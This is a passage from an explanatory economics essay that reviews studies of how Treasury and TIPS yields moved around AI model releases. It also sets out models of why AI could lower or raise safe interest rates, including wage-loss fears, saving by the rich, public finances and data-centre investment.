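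With the shorter window, the p-value is 0.039 in the permutation test and 0.080 in the time-shift test. With the longer window, the p-values are 0.132 and 0.150. Testing many bonds at once makes a chance finding more likely, so all four p-values are corrected for this. Only the first is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

Longer windows contain more noise, so the weaker results in the longer window don't show that the effect isn't real. But it would be wrong to rely on the shorter window just because its results are clearer. Andrews and Farboodi explain that readers can get one p-value for both windows by doubling the smaller of the two. That gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test, which is suggestive evidence at best.

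### Good and bad news about AI

Andrews and Farboodi separate the releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them by using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first general AI system will arrive. The system would have to pass a demanding Turing test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge. For each release, they compare the median forecast 15 trading days before with the median 15 trading days after. The median date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

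Yields fell substantially around the 17 good-news releases and changed little around the 13 bad-news releases. The corrected p-values are:

| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast date moved closer | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast date moved closer | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast date moved further away | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
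| Forecast date moved further away | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The falls in yields coincide with more optimistic forecasts about AI progress, which is the strongest evidence that they have something to do with AI. If the researchers had picked up unrelated news instead, there would be no obvious reason for the two to coincide. But Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that yields would rise.

Andrews and Farboodi also rank the releases by how far the forecast moved and compare this ranking with the changes in yields. With the shorter window, the more forecasters brought the date forward, the more yields tended to fall. For ten-year TIPS, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.61, where 1 would be an exact match. The corrected p-value is 0.003 with the shorter window but 0.441 with the longer one.

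The figure of 0.003 probably overstates the evidence, because this test treats the 30 releases as independent. xAI and Google released Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on consecutive days in November 2025, so the change in yields is almost the same for both releases, as is the change in forecasts. Counting them separately makes any match between yields and forecasts look more reliable than it is.

If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should presumably raise them, but it doesn't seem to. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. Metaculus forecasters also estimate the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040, and their estimate rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the 17 good-news ones. However, this estimate has been above 95% since autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so the averages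 come almost entirely from the earliest releases and can't explain why yields didn't rise around disappointing releases in 2024 and 2025.

The good-news result survives several other checks:

- The falls stay similar without any one release. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude 1 four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Without certain sets of two or three releases, the falls are no longer significant.
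- Yields still fall significantly at long maturities after the researchers adjust for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.
- The falls at long maturities also stand out when the computer picks its random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases or Treasury auctions.
- Estimates for 2023, 2024 and 2025 point in the same direction, though each is imprecise. The estimate for 2024 includes only three good-news releases.

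The 2025 estimate is particularly useful because an earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi focused on releases in 2023 and 2024. The pattern persisted in the new data, where patterns found by luck usually disappear. This is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the list of companies and the statistical method also changed between versions.

### Shares, corporate bonds and default insurance

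Share prices didn't react in the same way as bond yields. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia both moved much as they did around random dates, apart from brief periods early in the windows. Nvidia's shares may not have shown a clear reaction because good news about AI could raise expected profits while also raising fears of competition. They are also so volatile that an effect of a few percent would be hard to detect with 30 releases.

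Corporate bond yields fell around good-news releases, as Treasury yields did. The corporate spread, the extra yield companies pay over what the government pays, shrank slightly but not significantly. It widened significantly around bad-news releases. Investors may have become more worried about companies that depend on AI, though Andrews and Farboodi warn that the spreads are hard to interpret.

The researchers also examine credit default swaps, which are insurance contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. If investors thought AI would improve the US government's finances, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper. Around model releases, its price stayed close to its average around random dates, except early in the windows around good-news releases. This is some evidence against the idea that yields fell because AI made government debt safer. But the contracts cover only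 five years, and any effect of AI on government finances could come later.

### What the falls would mean in a simple model

To infer changes in belief from the falls in yields, Andrews and Farboodi use a model in which a single household represents the whole economy. They look at forward real rates for years eleven to twenty because they assume AI will have begun to affect long-run growth by then. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points around the average release, relative to their usual movement over a window of that length.

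The Ramsey rule gives two simple explanations. If γ is 2, each point of expected growth adds two points to the real rate, so a fall of 0.098 points implies that investors expect growth to be 0.049 points a year lower. If growth expectations didn't change, the combined yearly chance of extinction or of an economy so rich that nobody needs the money from a bond must have fallen by 0.098 points.

Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates. But uncertainty about the long-run growth rate compounds over time, so it would lower forward rates more at longer horizons. Andrews and Farboodi find that forward rates fell by about the same amount at every horizon from year eleven onward, so they conclude that uncertainty played little part.

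They also have evidence that a lower chance of an extreme outcome can't be the only cause. Extinction would make TIPS and ordinary Treasury bonds equally worthless, so a lower chance of it should raise both prices by the same proportion. But ordinary bonds rose more than TIPS at long maturities, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation in the long run. The difference is only marginally significant at many maturities, and it could also arise if TIPS became harder to trade around these dates.

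Andrews and Farboodi doubt the model's numbers because they are surprisingly large. Over 30 releases, they add up to a cut of 1.47 percentage points in investors' forecast of long-run annual growth, or of 2.93 points in the yearly chance they assign to an extreme outcome. For that chance to fall so far, investors in November 2022 must have put it at 2.93% or more a year from the early 2030s onward, or about 45% over twenty years. Few people would say bond investors believed this before ChatGPT. Real yields were around 1.6% at the time, so without this belief they would have been about −1.4%.

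Part of the problem is that adding up the changes across releases counts the same fall in yields several times. In 2025 there were 16 releases in about 250 trading days, so the average day fell within almost four of the longer windows.

The model also assumes that people can insure themselves against every risk and that the growth AI will bring is unrelated to when an extreme outcome occurs. Its authors consider both assumptions implausible. In models with richer and poorer households, good news about AI can lower safe yields even while raising expected growth.

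Andrews and Farboodi have become more cautious about interpreting the falls. In July 2025, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) interpreted them as a sign that investors had lowered their growth expectations, their fear of extinction or both. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of a September 2025 version, titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, with the one-word answer "No". The 2026 version has the same title but concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because releases seem to move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. That conclusion depends on the releases having caused the falls, but not on why they did.

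### Open-weight and closed models

Almost all the models in these samples are closed, meaning the company keeps the model on its own computers and sells access. Anyone can download, run or modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the study with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models, using windows of 15 trading days on either side of each release.

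Yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. By the end of the window, the 30-year Treasury yield had fallen by about 18 basis points around the average closed release and risen by about 13 around the average open release. The 30-year TIPS yield moved less, falling by 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rising by 7 to 9 around open ones. Across all 47 models, Björkegren found an average effect close to zero.

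The fall in yields around closed releases and the gap between the two groups hold up in most of his checks. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in some tests it could be due to chance. Andrews and Farboodi also added 14 Meta and DeepSeek release dates to their own sample. Yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant, as expected if open releases have a weaker or opposite effect.

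This makes it harder to believe that yields respond only to AI becoming more capable, since open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren suggests that open models may let many more firms build their own AI systems, and that those firms then borrow to invest. Investors might instead take closed releases as a sign that a few companies will keep most of the gains.

Björkegren also considers the possibility that release dates coincide by chance with other events that move yields. With about two dozen models in each group, luck could produce a difference between the groups, especially since researchers can divide the models in many ways. He tried dividing them by quality, by distance from the best existing model and, for open models, by whether the developer was Chinese. None of these explained the changes in yields as well as openness did.

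He found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AI sooner and those after which they expected it later. Andrews and Farboodi got their clearest result from this same comparison. His sample mixes open and closed models, whose effects could offset each other. Among closed models alone, yields fell more when forecasters expected AI sooner, but the estimate is extremely imprecise. The evidence for a link between yields and good news about AI therefore still comes mainly from one study.

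### Falls that begin before the release

In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. In Björkegren's daily estimates, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 19.5 basis points over the whole window around closed releases, with 12.5 of those coming before release day.

Leaks could explain some of this, but to explain the whole pattern, they would regularly have to reach bond investors two or three weeks before a release. The known examples have shorter lead times. METR had GPT-4.5 for a week before its release. Björkegren points out that a prediction market on GPT-5's release date began to move only four days ahead, although information about how much better the model would be had been trickling out for months.

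The other possibility is that something else was lowering yields in the weeks before releases. Andrews and Farboodi argue that leaks before the window would make their estimates too small. That is true if investors were reacting to AI, but the argument doesn't apply if the early falls had another cause.

Investors can also react late. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and press reports attributed the plunge in Nvidia's shares on 27 January to R1. A window has to be fairly long to include both early leaks and late reactions, but a longer window also contains more unrelated news.

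### Three-day windows and the neutral rate

Christensen and Rudebusch use much shorter windows, from the day before each release to the day after. They argue that investors have a strong financial incentive to work out quickly what news means, and that longer windows pick up too many unrelated events. Their sample includes 26 of the releases and ends in September 2025. They also correct the date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024.

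The ten-year Treasury yield also fell in these windows, by an average of 1.32 basis points a day over 75 days. That is almost 4 basis points per release, or about one percentage point in total. The ten-year TIPS yield fell by a similar amount.

Christensen and Rudebusch then use four statistical models to estimate the neutral rate from TIPS prices after removing the term premium. Each of the four estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points over the release windows, spread fairly evenly across releases, even though all four rose over the decade. The five-year forward real yield starting five years ahead fell by about 63 basis points over the same days. A lower neutral rate accounts for roughly half of that fall. Lower premiums presumably account for the rest, but a fall in premiums is weak evidence about expected growth.

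The statistical support is modest. One of the four estimates shows a significant fall at the 5% level, two show a significant fall only at the 10% level, and the fourth shows none at either level. The releases are also mostly the ones that Andrews and Farboodi studied, so the result shows that the falls don't depend on long windows, but it doesn't independently confirm them with new events.

Christensen and Rudebusch found similar falls in yields around the Federal Reserve's meetings. Between January 2020 and September 2025, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 0.98 basis points a day in three-day windows around the meetings, and all four estimates of the neutral rate also fell. A fall of about one basis point a day around AI releases therefore looks less unusual.

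## How AI could speed up growth and still leave safe rates flat or lower

Safe yields have tended to fall when AI companies release new models. If those releases make people expect faster growth, yields should rise under the Ramsey rule. Several economists have described ways AI could speed up growth without raising safe rates. For example, people who fear losing their wages might want more safe bonds, or AI might move income to people who save most of it. These mechanisms weaken only the argument that expecting faster growth raises rates, and fear of extinction should still raise them.

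### Workers who fear for their wages

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one household that receives all the income. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, drops this assumption in the 2026 model in which the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6 percentage points to more than 20, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reposted.

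A much simpler example shows how unequal gains can lower the safe rate. Workers and company owners each account for half of all consumption. Every year there is a 2% chance that AI arrives, which halves the workers' consumption and doubles the owners', so that total consumption rises by 25%. In years without this event, everyone's consumption grows by 2%. With γ at 2 and impatience of 1% a year, each group would be content with its current saving at a different real rate:

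| Whose consumption sets the rate | Real rate |
|---|---|
| Anyone's, with no chance of AI | 5.0% |
| A single household with average consumption | 5.7% |
| Owners | 6.5% |
| Workers | −1.1% |

Workers would accept a safe bond that loses 1.1% a year because it still pays out after AI has halved their consumption, when an extra dollar is worth four times as much to them. If workers alone set the price of bonds, the prospect of AI would lower the safe rate by about six points, even though AI would make the economy as a whole richer.

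Halperin objected to the Citrini essay that someone has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces. That also applies here, where the owners receive it. They expect to be much richer, so at any rate below 6.5% they want to borrow and spend some of their future income now. Workers can hold the safe rate down only if owners can't borrow much or don't want to. Chow and colleagues also argue that wealthier investors have more influence on asset prices, which would give the owners' rate more weight.

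If the owners can borrow from workers for a year at a time, the safe rate in the example settles at about 2.8%, still well below the 5% the Ramsey rule predicts. A 2% yearly chance of AI can add only about 2 points to the rate the owners will pay, however rich they expect to become. But if workers fear a deep enough fall in their consumption, the rate they will accept can drop by any amount.

Chow and colleagues also reply to worries about inequality by arguing that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit most people. This argument is weaker against Maresca's 2026 model, where growth reaches only 11%, because an economy could plausibly grow at that rate for some time while many wages fell.

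In his model, shareholders would expect to earn more than 20% a year, so capital would be expensive even with a safe rate near zero. If dividends grew at 11% a year forever and investors required a return of less than 11%, a share would be worth an infinite amount. The safe rate can therefore be zero during a lasting boom of that size only if investors demand at least 11 points more for holding shares.

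Workers who fear AI could also buy shares in AI companies. A share that triples in value when AI arrives protects a worker better than a bond that keeps its value. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares because they expect an AI singularity to greatly reduce their consumption. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, argues that this demand raises the price of AI shares, since most investors can't buy a stake in privately owned AI capital. He used an AI system to generate the paper, except for most of the preface, and published the code.

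In Chen's model, investors pay extra for AI shares because the shares do well when the investors themselves do badly. Investors in Maresca's model demand a large premium for holding shares, so they must expect shares to do badly when they most need the money. The two models cover different shares, so both could be right. But if frightened workers prefer AI shares to Treasury bonds, their fear lowers the safe rate less.

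### A race for wealth before AI arrives

A year earlier, Maresca had concluded that the prospect of AI would raise interest rates by far more than the Ramsey rule suggests. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI arrives at an unknown date, replaces all human labour and raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI workers. How many of these a household controls depends on how much capital it owned on the day AI arrived:

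household's AI labour = (k/K)^λ ÷ average of (k/K)^λ across households

Here k is the household's capital and K is the average. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same amount of AI labour, and the model becomes the one Chow and colleagues use, without the risk of extinction. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. Maresca calculates interest rates for the first year in which households take AI seriously, using arrival dates based on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and by users of Metaculus:

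| Forecast | λ | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Under the Metaculus forecast, raising λ from 0, where wealth doesn't matter, to 1 adds 13 percentage points to the one-year rate. Raising it from 1 to 4 adds only about 2 more.

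When λ is 1, households initially save about 80% of output. So much saving would normally push interest rates down, but in this model capital, unlike a bond, comes with a claim on future AI labour. Suppose a machine costs $100 and earns 3% a year, and there is a 5% chance that AI arrives next year and gives the machine's owner AI labour worth $150. Ignoring risk and the lower value of money in a boom, the machine's expected return is 10.5%. A bond has to pay about as much, or households would borrow without limit to buy machines.

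The race leaves everyone worse off. Households in the model are identical, so they all save the same extra amount and end up with the same share of AI labour they would have had if nobody had saved more. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

The result can reverse depending on how useful a safe bond is to its holder when AI arrives. In the 2025 model, everyone shares equally in the boom, so nobody needs the bond as insurance against becoming poor, and people who hold bonds instead of capital miss out on AI labour. If households differ in what they own and earn, AI can make some of them poorer. A bond then becomes valuable insurance for those households, and the safe rate can fall.

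A smaller change to the 2025 model would have a similar effect. If bonds counted as much as machines towards a household's share of AI labour, bonds would no longer have to pay more than machines. The safe rate would then match the ordinary return on capital, which falls as households save more. Whether bonds should count depends partly on how suddenly AI arrives. An investor who sees AI coming can sell her Treasury bonds and buy shares in minutes, but after a sudden breakthrough share prices might already have jumped before she could buy.

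Actual interest rates look too low for such a race to be under way. Five-year real yields were 2.58% in late November 2026, while the model's one-year rates rise above 9% as soon as households believe the forecasts. Either most savers don't believe the forecasts or they don't respond as the model's households do. Maresca describes the 80% saving rates as extreme and expects borrowing limits, differing beliefs and gradual automation to moderate the response.

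### Saving by the rich

Rich households save a larger share of their income than poor ones. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, total saving rises, which could lower the safe rate even if nobody is afraid of AI. The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero builds a model around this effect in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026).

Workers in the model own nothing and spend their whole wage. Owners value their wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy, and θ measures how strongly. Once the economy has settled down, owners spend exactly what their wealth W earns, so their consumption c equals R × W, where R is the real rate. They are content to keep their wealth constant if R = ρ − θc. Combining the two gives:

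R = ρ / (1 + θW)

If impatience is 4% a year and θW is one third, the real rate is 3%. If the owners' wealth then triples, θW becomes 1 and the rate falls to 2%. If θ were zero, the rate would stay at 4% however rich they became.

Accumulating capital usually lowers its return, because each new machine has fewer workers to run it. In the model, AI delays this because data centres can do tasks that would otherwise need workers. Firms can add conventional machines and AI labour in proportion, which keeps the payout on capital constant until they run short of power or data, or struggle to absorb more AI. Until then, owners accept lower returns as they get richer, but capital still pays as much as before, so they are willing to hold more of it.

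As a result, the economy can settle into either of two steady states, one with little AI capital and a higher interest rate, or one with a lot of AI capital and a lower rate. Wages are higher in the second because workers have more conventional machines to work with, but wages make up a smaller share of total income.

The economy won't move from the first to the second if investors price capital correctly. Caballero argues that they have to overestimate its returns for a while. This raises share prices and investment, and it also raises the real interest rate, which equals the actual return plus the extra return investors wrongly expect. If capital really earns 3% and they expect 4 points more, the real rate is 7%. The error fades as evidence comes in, following this formula:

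x = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

Here x₀ is the initial error, h₀ is how quickly investors learn at the start and t is time in years. With h₀ at 0.5, an error of 4 points shrinks to 2 after two years and to 1 after six. If firms have built enough capital by the time investors lose their optimism, share prices fall but the economy continues towards the state with more capital and a lower rate. If not, share prices crash and the economy gradually returns to where it started.

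Caballero's view of the boom seems to have changed between versions of his paper. In the abstract of his May 2026 draft, *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, he called the high valuations rational but fragile. In the July revision, the lower interest rate comes only after a boom that investors finance by mistake.

The low rate in Caballero's model applies to an economy that has become richer and stopped growing, so the model does not show that rates can stay low during explosive growth. Consumption is constant in both of the states where the economy can settle, so the formula for R contains no growth term. When consumption is still growing, its growth rate is added to the real rate point for point, as in the Ramsey rule with γ at 1. Caballero describes his figures as illustrative, so they are not estimates of how far rates might fall.

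Caballero considers his model consistent with the falls in yields that Andrews and Farboodi found. The release of a new AI model could persuade investors that the economy will end up with more capital and a lower interest rate. But in Caballero's model, rates also rise during the buildout, so good news about AI should raise real rates for the next several years and lower them only later. The fall in forward rates from year eleven onward fits this pattern if the boom is over by then, but the fall in ten-year real yields is harder to explain.

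Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed AI models and rose around releases of open ones. If investors expect closed models to enrich a few companies' shareholders and open models to spread the gains, extra saving by the rich would lower rates mainly after closed releases. Fear of lost wages could produce the same pattern, and neither he nor Caballero tests either explanation directly.

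More saving by the rich could also hurt growth. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas considers what happens if automation shifts income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners who already have nearly everything they want. Total spending could then fall so far that the economy shrinks. Interest rates would presumably be low in that case too, but there would be no boom. Caballero's model avoids this outcome because the owners' saving pays for new capital.

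### Public finances

Faster growth would also raise tax revenue, which could make government bonds more attractive and lower their yields even if growth pushed the underlying real rate up. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that this explains why yields fall when AI companies release new models.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, estimates that if productivity growth were a tenth of a percentage point lower each year for a decade, federal revenue would be $572 billion lower, but mandatory spending, mostly on pensions and healthcare, would be only $43 billion lower. Much of this spending depends on how many people turn 65, and Social Security pensions rise with prices, not wages, once someone has retired. Extra growth therefore raises revenue much more than spending.

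The three economists calculate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4% of its market value of $32.1 trillion. The effect is large because the government expects to run deficits for decades. They value the budget balances of the next thirty years at −$12.5 trillion, so all of the debt's value depends on surpluses after 2055. Even a small improvement in the budget is therefore large compared with the value of the debt.

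If investors fully priced this in, Treasury yields would fall by about 70 basis points according to the main text of their post, but by 101 according to its notes. Chow and colleagues reported an average duration of four years for privately held Treasury bonds. The price of a bond with that duration rises by 4% when its yield falls by about 1 point, which agrees with the larger figure. The post is also inconsistent about how much revenue rises when GDP rises by 1%, giving 1.07% in some places and 1.53% in another.

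A bond promises fixed payments, so faster growth can raise its price only by changing how investors value those payments. Of the 101 basis points, Kung and colleagues attribute 39 to lower expected inflation, 44 to a smaller term premium and 17 to a higher convenience yield, which is the return investors give up because Treasury bonds are easy to sell and useful as collateral. Lower expected inflation doesn't reduce real yields, so TIPS yields would fall by roughly 60 basis points at most.

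That could hide the effect of a modest boom. The calculation assumes that real rates rise about one for one with growth in the long run, so 0.1 percentage points of extra growth would add only about 0.1 points to the rate. KfW (2026), the German state development bank, reports that the CBO expects AI to add 0.1 points to yearly growth, and that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas has estimated 0.3 points. But if growth rose from 2% to 30%, the same assumption would add about 28 points to real rates, far more than any premium in today's yields could offset.

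The effect also becomes implausibly large well before then. Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra half a percentage point of growth would add $6.5 trillion to the value of the debt. Their two figures for yields imply a corresponding fall of roughly 3.5 to 5 points, which would have left the ten-year Treasury yield of November 2026 between zero and 1.6%. Investors are unlikely to count on such a large gain, because Congress could spend it. Kung and colleagues point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

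Kung and colleagues don't attribute the falls in yields to a lower chance of default, so their explanation is compatible with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that insurance against a US government default mostly didn't become cheaper around AI releases. That finding is evidence against a default-based explanation, but it provides little evidence about inflation or the term premium. Slides by Lustig (2026) contrast the American case with Britain in September 2022, when the government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. British yields and the cost of insuring against a British default rose together, which he describes as a different channel from the one in the United States.

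PIMCO provides some support for this, estimating that lower term premiums account for about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases. The other half then comes from lower expected short-term rates. Lower expected inflation could explain some of that half, but Christensen and Rudebusch found that their estimates of the neutral real rate also fell. Kung and colleagues assume that growth raises real rates, which would push the neutral rate up rather than down.

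One point in favour of their explanation is that it implies plausible changes in beliefs. They find that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 6.6 basis points in three-day windows around 17 releases. They estimate that this would require expected yearly growth to rise by only about a hundredth of a percentage point per release. Andrews and Farboodi's simple model needed much larger revisions to explain the yields in their study.

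Extra growth might improve the budget less than the CBO's estimates suggest. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists five reasons:

- People may live longer and draw pensions for more years.
- Workers who lose their jobs may need income support.
- Income may shift from wages to capital, which the government taxes more lightly on average.
- Higher interest rates may increase the cost of the debt.
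- Rivalry over AI may increase military spending.

*AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) reports that AI could reduce deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that research by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve casts doubt on more than half of that. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers scenarios in which faster growth comes with lost jobs and a larger share of income for capital.

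This explanation is hard to combine with the ones based on inequality because of the third reason on the list. If AI moves income from wages to profits, workers may want more safe bonds and owners may save more, both of which lower the safe rate. But the same shift would slow the growth of tax revenue, leaving less money to support the value of the debt.

### New goods and habits

The mechanisms so far depend on who gets the gains from AI. Scanlon (2019) and Trammell (2024) explore the objection that new products keep extra spending valuable. This objection applies even if everyone shares the gains equally.

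Imagine a person who divides her spending C equally among n products. She spends C/n on each, so an extra dollar is worth (C/n)^(−γ) to her. It loses value only if her spending grows faster than the number of products. If that number grows at a rate v, the Ramsey rule without uncertainty or extinction becomes:

r = ρ + γ(g − v)

If γ is 1, impatience is 1% and growth is 30%, the real rate is 31% with no new products and 16% if the number of products grows by 15% a year. To keep the rate at 3%, the number of products would have to grow by 28% a year, doubling about every two and a half years, and people would have to want each new product as much as the old ones.

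New products also appeared throughout the decades that Chow and colleagues studied. Their average estimate, that real rates rise by 0.53 points for each extra point of expected growth, therefore includes the effect of new products at their usual pace. New products would keep rates flat during an AI boom only if AI created many more of them per point of growth than earlier technologies did. This could happen, since AI research might produce new medicines more readily than bigger houses. Savers would also have to expect these products before anyone had invented them.

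Share prices provide another test. If investors expected growth of 30% a year for a long time and the safe rate stayed at 3%, the share market as a whole would soar, because future dividends would grow much faster than investors discounted them, unless the risk premium was enormous. But the S&P 500 moved little around AI releases, so the releases don't look like the main reason yields fell.

Habits have a weaker effect on safe rates. Suppose people judge their consumption entirely against what they are used to, and that standard rises as fast as their consumption. In a common version, where satisfaction depends on the ratio of consumption to the standard, the real rate becomes ρ + g whatever the value of γ. With γ at 2 and growth of 30%, the rate falls from 61% to 31%, but that would still be too high to miss.

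Habits matter more when people fear a loss. Someone who spends $100 a day and feels she needs $80 has $20 to spare. A 10% fall in her spending halves that amount, and with γ at 2 an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to her. In the earlier example, workers had to lose half their consumption before an extra dollar became that much more valuable. If people depend this heavily on what they are used to, even a modest threat to wages could make them eager to hold safe bonds.

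### Telling the mechanisms apart

Safe yields alone can't show which of these mechanisms is at work, because several of them would lower yields. Share prices and corporate credit spreads can help tell them apart. The table shows what each mechanism would do if investors came to expect faster growth from AI. Most of the models leave out corporate default, so the entries for credit spreads are largely inferences from how each mechanism works.

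| Mechanism | Safe real yields | Shares | Credit spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the boom (Ramsey rule) | Higher | Higher or lower, depending on γ | Little change |
| Workers fear for their wages | Lower | Cheap relative to dividends, because the premium is large | Probably wider |
| Workers buy AI shares as insurance | Lower, but by less | AI shares more expensive | Unclear |
| Households race to own capital | Much higher | Expensive relative to profits | Unclear |
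| The rich save more | Higher during the boom, lower afterwards | Too high during the boom, then a correction | Probably wider in the correction |
| Public finances improve | Lower if growth rises slightly, higher if it explodes | Little direct effect | Slightly wider, because Treasury bonds gain most |
| New products keep spending valuable | Little change | Much higher | Little change |
| People get used to being richer | Higher, but by less if γ is above 1 | Little change | Little change |

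## Whether AI investment is raising the neutral rate

AI could raise real interest rates even if it doesn't change how much households save. Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and they compete for that money with home builders, governments and other firms. If this competition lasts, it should raise the neutral rate.

### How investment demand raises rates

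Suppose a server costs $100 and loses a quarter of its value each year, and the firm that buys it needs a real return of 15%. The server has to earn $40 a year, $25 to cover the lost value and $15 for investors. The firm gives its first servers the most profitable work, so each extra one earns less, and the firm stops buying when the next would earn $40. If better AI models raise what every server earns by half, the last server earns $60, and the firm buys more until the next one would again earn $40.

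The firm can pay for these servers by selling bonds or shares, or with cash it would otherwise have kept in Treasury bills or paid to shareholders. Each option leaves less money for other borrowers, who bid up rates until people save more or builders drop some of their projects.

Most of those projects will not be data centres. If investors require one more percentage point of return, the server has to earn $41 instead of $40, an increase of 2.5%. If the required return on an ordinary $100 machine that loses 7% of its value a year rises from 5% to 6%, the machine has to earn $13 instead of $12, an increase of 8%. These rates come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). In the paper's model, a one-point rise in required returns reduces firms' demand for AI capital by about 4% and for other capital by about 11%. Houses wear out even more slowly,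 so home building is especially sensitive to interest rates.

Foreign lending or weaker investment elsewhere in the economy can limit the rise in the real rate. In the hypothetical economy described earlier, $20 billion of new projects raised the real rate from 3% to 4%. If each percentage-point increase attracted $20 billion a year from abroad, the rate would rise only to 3.5%. Without foreign money, it would also rise only to 3.5% if home builders wanted to invest $10 billion less than before.

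American companies can draw on foreign saving more easily while other countries are not having an investment boom too. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh said in October that the surge in American investment was not equally visible elsewhere, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Chair refrains on rate moves, calls AI a 'positive supply shock'* (2026). If other countries start investing on the same scale, their savers will have less to lend to the United States.

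### The size of the boom

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter add up the five companies' capital spending, mainly from their financial filings, and compare it with the size of the American economy:

| Year | Capital spending | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 3.3% |
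| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 19.2% |

For comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The 2026 figure is based mostly on the companies' own forecasts. The 2027 figure is the researchers' estimate, because none of the companies had published a formal forecast for that year.

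The shares are approximate because the companies spend some of this money outside the United States and some on things like Amazon's warehouses. The totals also leave out smaller builders such as Elon Musk's xAI and four specialist data-centre companies, which together spent another $38 billion in 2025.

American households, firms and government together save roughly 17% of GDP before depreciation is subtracted. The five companies' spending equals about 7% of that saving in 2025 and 14% in 2026. World saving is roughly $30 trillion a year, so the same spending is little more than 1% of it in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026. Because the boom is large relative to American saving but small relative to world saving, its effect on rates depends heavily on how readily foreigners lend to the United States.

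### A rough estimate of the effect

Government borrowing also draws on the supply of saving, and economists have measured its effect on rates. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a 2009 study by Thomas Laubach, which found that long-term real rates rise by about 0.25 percentage points when the projected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. The five companies' spending grew by about 1.8% of GDP between 2022 and 2026. If this spending affects rates as much as government borrowing does, its growth has raised long-term real rates by about 0.45 points, and the spending estimated for 2027 would bring the total increase to 0.7 points.

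The estimate could be too high, because Laubach studied projected deficits, which investors may expect to last, whereas companies could cut AI spending sharply within a year. The calculation also treats all the growth in AI spending as extra demand, even though other kinds of investment have weakened. But the estimate could also be too low. Some households save more when the government borrows, expecting higher taxes later. They have no such reason to save when Oracle borrows, so a dollar of AI investment could raise rates by more than a dollar of deficit would.

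Rachel uses his model of the advanced economies instead of a fixed elasticity like this one. When he adds an AI-driven growth boom, the neutral rate rises by about 1 percentage point over several years. Without AI or other new forces, he puts the rate at about 0.6% in 2025, with a plausible range of 0% to 1.2%. An extra percentage point would still leave the rate below its pre-2008 level.

### Weaker housing investment

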